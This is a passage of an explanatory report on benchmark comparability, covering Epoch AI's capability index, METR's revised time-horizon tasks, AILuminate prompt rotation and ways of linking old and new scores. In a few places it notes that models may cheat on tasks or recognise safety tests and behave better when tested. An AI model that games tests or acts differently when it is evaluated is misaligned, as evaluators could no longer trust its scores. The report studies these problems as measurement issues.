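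The slopes matter because the same gain in capability raises scores more on some benchmarks than on others. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on Epoch's scale, but when a model's capability rises from 145 to 150, its expected score rises by 10 percentage points on WeirdML and by 24 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models have no margin of error, and every other model's margin applies to its position relative to them. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near either end give little information about its level.

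The links depend on the scores being comparable. If one laboratory ran a benchmark with worked examples in the prompt and another ran it without, any resulting gap in scores would count in the index as a difference between models. In its introduction to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, Epoch AI called the work an early attempt and listed like-for-like scores among the things still to be built. Having too few shared results also weakens the links. Anthropic has its own version of the index, which uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones because so little data connects the two, according to *Epoch AI*, an online guide to the group.

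People already base large claims on this scale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an assessment of Anthropic which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. A claim about acceleration requires that the scale rank models correctly and that a one-point gain at the top, where the newest benchmarks dominate, represent as much progress as a one-point gain lower down.

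A safety version would need at least two or three separate scales, given the factors found in the eight safety benchmarks. It would also need a set of models tested on both the old and new tests with the same prompts and judges. Many safety scores would be unusable because they fall outside Epoch's range of 10% to 90%, as Claude Opus's did on the 40 agent scenarios. And if newer models behave better because they recognise tests, the index would combine that error from every benchmark into one smooth trend.

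### METR's revised task set

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks that models can complete. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 (METR, 2026). It added 73, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring was faulty or models could cheat. It also switched to different software for running the tests.

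METR then retested 14 of the 33 models it had already measured. The estimates did not all move in the same direction.

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
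| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The trend became steeper because the older models' estimates fell and the newer models' rose. Since 2023, horizons had doubled every 165 days according to the old set and every 131 days according to the new one, which is equivalent to growing 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold a year. Some of the difference may come from the smaller selection of retested models, but METR attributes it mainly to new tasks with a slightly different mix of difficulty. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post written after the release, called the faster estimates the most relevant news for people who follow AI. No model had changed, so the news was about the measurement as well as about AI.

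To separate the effects of the software and the tasks, METR ran five models on the old tasks using both software systems. Some estimates moved noticeably, but not in a consistent direction (GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164). Three models run on the new tasks got nearly the same results on both systems. METR therefore considers the software a small part of the change.

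To estimate the longer trend since 2019, METR combined new estimates with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it had not retested. It did not correct for the change in tasks. The doubling time stayed at 196 days. If the three oldest models' horizons would have fallen as GPT-4's did, the long trend should be steeper too, but nobody can tell without retesting them.

Test scores also depend on the statistical analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported that it had corrected a modelling mistake. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. METR could apply it to every model because it had kept the results of each run.

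The same report shows how much a few published tasks can matter. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, changed most models' horizons by only 5–10%, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's from almost 12 hours to just over 7. At one doubling every 131 days, that is about three months of progress. Nearly all of the difference came from five tasks in a set called RE-Bench. METR thinks the model's success was probably genuine, because Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks and the model also did well on similar work elsewhere, but a leak would have produced the same numbers.

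Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a further problem with comparing horizons. They estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI models and compared this with how long the task took humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took humans longer were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon is in this range, so its fall of 57% may reflect only a small change in its estimated ability.

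Uncertainty about how long humans take to complete the tasks affects the trend less than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for this uncertainty and for failed human attempts. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a consistent error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons. The trend is less robust to the choice of tasks, since changing them had shortened the doubling time by a fifth.

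Larger task sets also saturate quickly. By February, METR (2026) described the new set as nearly saturated, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published another revision in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the revision adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, such as designing an evaluation for METR's researchers to judge. Such tasks require judgement as well as coding, and people rather than a program score them. Results on them may belong on a different scale, even if the scores are linked carefully.

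### Rotating prompts in AILuminate

A safety benchmark can also change gradually. MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks, runs AILuminate, which tests chatbots with 24,000 human-written prompts in 12 hazard categories. MLCommons keeps these prompts private and holds others in reserve. During 2026 it has been building a system for deciding when to replace prompts.

This system replaces a prompt when statistics on it show, for example, that it no longer separates safer models from less safe ones or that nearly every model passes it. After each change, the system checks whether the set still covers all the hazards and a suitable range of difficulty. The people who write the next prompts then get instructions to fill any gaps.

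Replacing prompts that have become too easy keeps a benchmark informative, but it also lowers scores. Suppose a model passes 90 of 100 prompts, and the tester replaces 40 that every model passes. If the model passes 50 of the remaining 60 and 24 of the 40 replacements, its score falls from 90% to 74%, although the model has not changed. Matching the new set's overall difficulty to the old set's reduces this effect, but the tester still has to run some models on both sets to measure the remaining difference.

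MLCommons also plans to have human reviewers assess more of the answers that are hard for its AI judges. That should make individual verdicts more accurate. But if the share of human verdicts grows while the prompts rotate, two parts of the test will change at once. Rescoring a fixed sample of old answers each time would separate their effects on scores.

Keeping the test private has a drawback here as well. Thousands of harmful prompts would normally set off a provider's abuse detection, so MLCommons arranges special access with the companies it tests. In principle, this access also lets a company see which requests are tests.

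### Retesting old models

Anyone who still has an old AI model can give it the new version of a test. The same model then takes both versions, so the link between their scores doesn't depend on anchor items behaving the same way across generations. PISA's organisers couldn't do this with their 2015 computer test, because the 15-year-olds of 2012 had grown older.

Retesting one model is not enough to link two versions of a test, because the retested models need to cover the whole range of ability, including the newest. If METR had retested only the two versions of GPT-4, it would have concluded that the new tasks reduced time horizons by roughly a third to a half. Applying that correction to GPT-5 would have lowered its estimate, which actually rose by 55%.

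Evaluating a model takes a moderate amount of work. METR says each one needs about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to check for cheating. Getting access to older models is harder. METR left out 19 of its 33 models, some because they were no longer publicly available and others because they needed a different setup or had been far from the frontier. It tested two OpenAI models, a version of GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks just before they were withdrawn, and had to use the old software.

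Models with downloadable weights are safer in this respect because a tester can store a copy. For a model behind an API, the tester depends on the company to keep it running unchanged. The tester can check for changes by comparing new answers with stored ones, which is how the change on TruthfulQA was found. A practical policy would be to choose several open models as permanent reference points and retest closed ones as soon as a company announces their retirement.

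Once a model is no longer available, testers can rescore it only if they have a record of its answers to individual questions. If they later find that 20 of 200 questions were faulty or had leaked, they can use that record to calculate a new score on the other 180, which they couldn't do from a published average. METR's revision left 102 of the original 170 tasks unchanged, and because METR publishes its data, other researchers can compare a retired model with its successors on those tasks alone.

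*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that records of each model's answers to individual questions should be a normal part of publishing results. Its team built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. Each record can hold the original question, the exact prompt, the model's settings, its answer and the scores.

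The team illustrates the need with the knowledge test MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Models released after mid-2024 scored higher on MMLU-Pro than models from before November 2023 had scored on MMLU. Nobody can tell from the total scores alone how much of the difference is real progress and how much comes from test questions in the training data.

An archive costs much less than retesting, but it contains no answers to questions that nobody asked the old models. OpenEval's coverage is also uneven, with 11 models for some datasets and 252 for others. A safety archive would have to withhold questions until they are no longer in use.

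### Linking assessments of companies

Nobody can retest the Anthropic or OpenAI of 2023, so an index team needs other ways to link old and new company scores. It could score some companies by both outside search and self-report in the same round, keep a core set of indicators fixed, or rescore stored evidence. The table assumes 12 companies and 100 indicators.

| Design | Extra cost | What it leaves unidentified |
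|---|---|---|
| Score six companies both ways | 600 searches and scoring decisions, half of a normal round | The mode effect in earlier years, and for companies that refuse to report |
| Keep 20 indicators fixed | Little work, but a fifth of the index slowly goes out of date | Change in anything the 20 do not cover, and whether companies have learned to satisfy them |
| Rescore the previous round's evidence | Up to 1,200 decisions, but no new searches | Anything the old search missed or the old form did not ask |

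Scoring companies both ways is the closest equivalent to giving one model two tests. The searchers have to finish before the companies' reports appear, or they will find the reports. The same scorers should then judge both files for each company, without knowing which came from the search, so that a difference between scorers isn't mistaken for a mode effect. Someone would first have to put the reports and search results into a common format, because otherwise the scorers could tell them apart.

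The team should choose six companies at random from those willing to report, with some from the top and some from the bottom of the previous ranking. If the mode effect varies between companies with a standard deviation of 6 points, using six companies would estimate the average effect to within about 6 points. Using all 12 would estimate it to within about 4, at twice the cost. Six companies are therefore enough to detect an effect of 10 points but not one of 5.

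The team can ask each company where and when it had already published each answer, and then check the links. This helps separate documents that the search missed from information that the company wrote for the form.

Fixed indicators can fail in the same way as a leaked anchor. Suppose four of the 20 core indicators can each be satisfied with a standard paragraph, and every company adds all four paragraphs without changing its practices. The average core score rises by 20 points out of 100. The team might notice by comparing these four with related indicators outside the core, such as whether a company that publishes a whistleblowing policy also reports how many cases it handled. If more companies publish policies but no more of them report cases, the rise probably reflects better paperwork.

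Rescoring works best combined with the other two designs. Suppose an index switches to self-report and raises its standards in the same year. Rescoring last year's files under the new standards measures the effect of the standards, and scoring six companies by both self-report and the old method measures the effect of the switch to self-report. To find out whether the two changes interact, the team would also need to score the six companies' new files under the old standards, which adds 1,200 scoring decisions but requires no new evidence.
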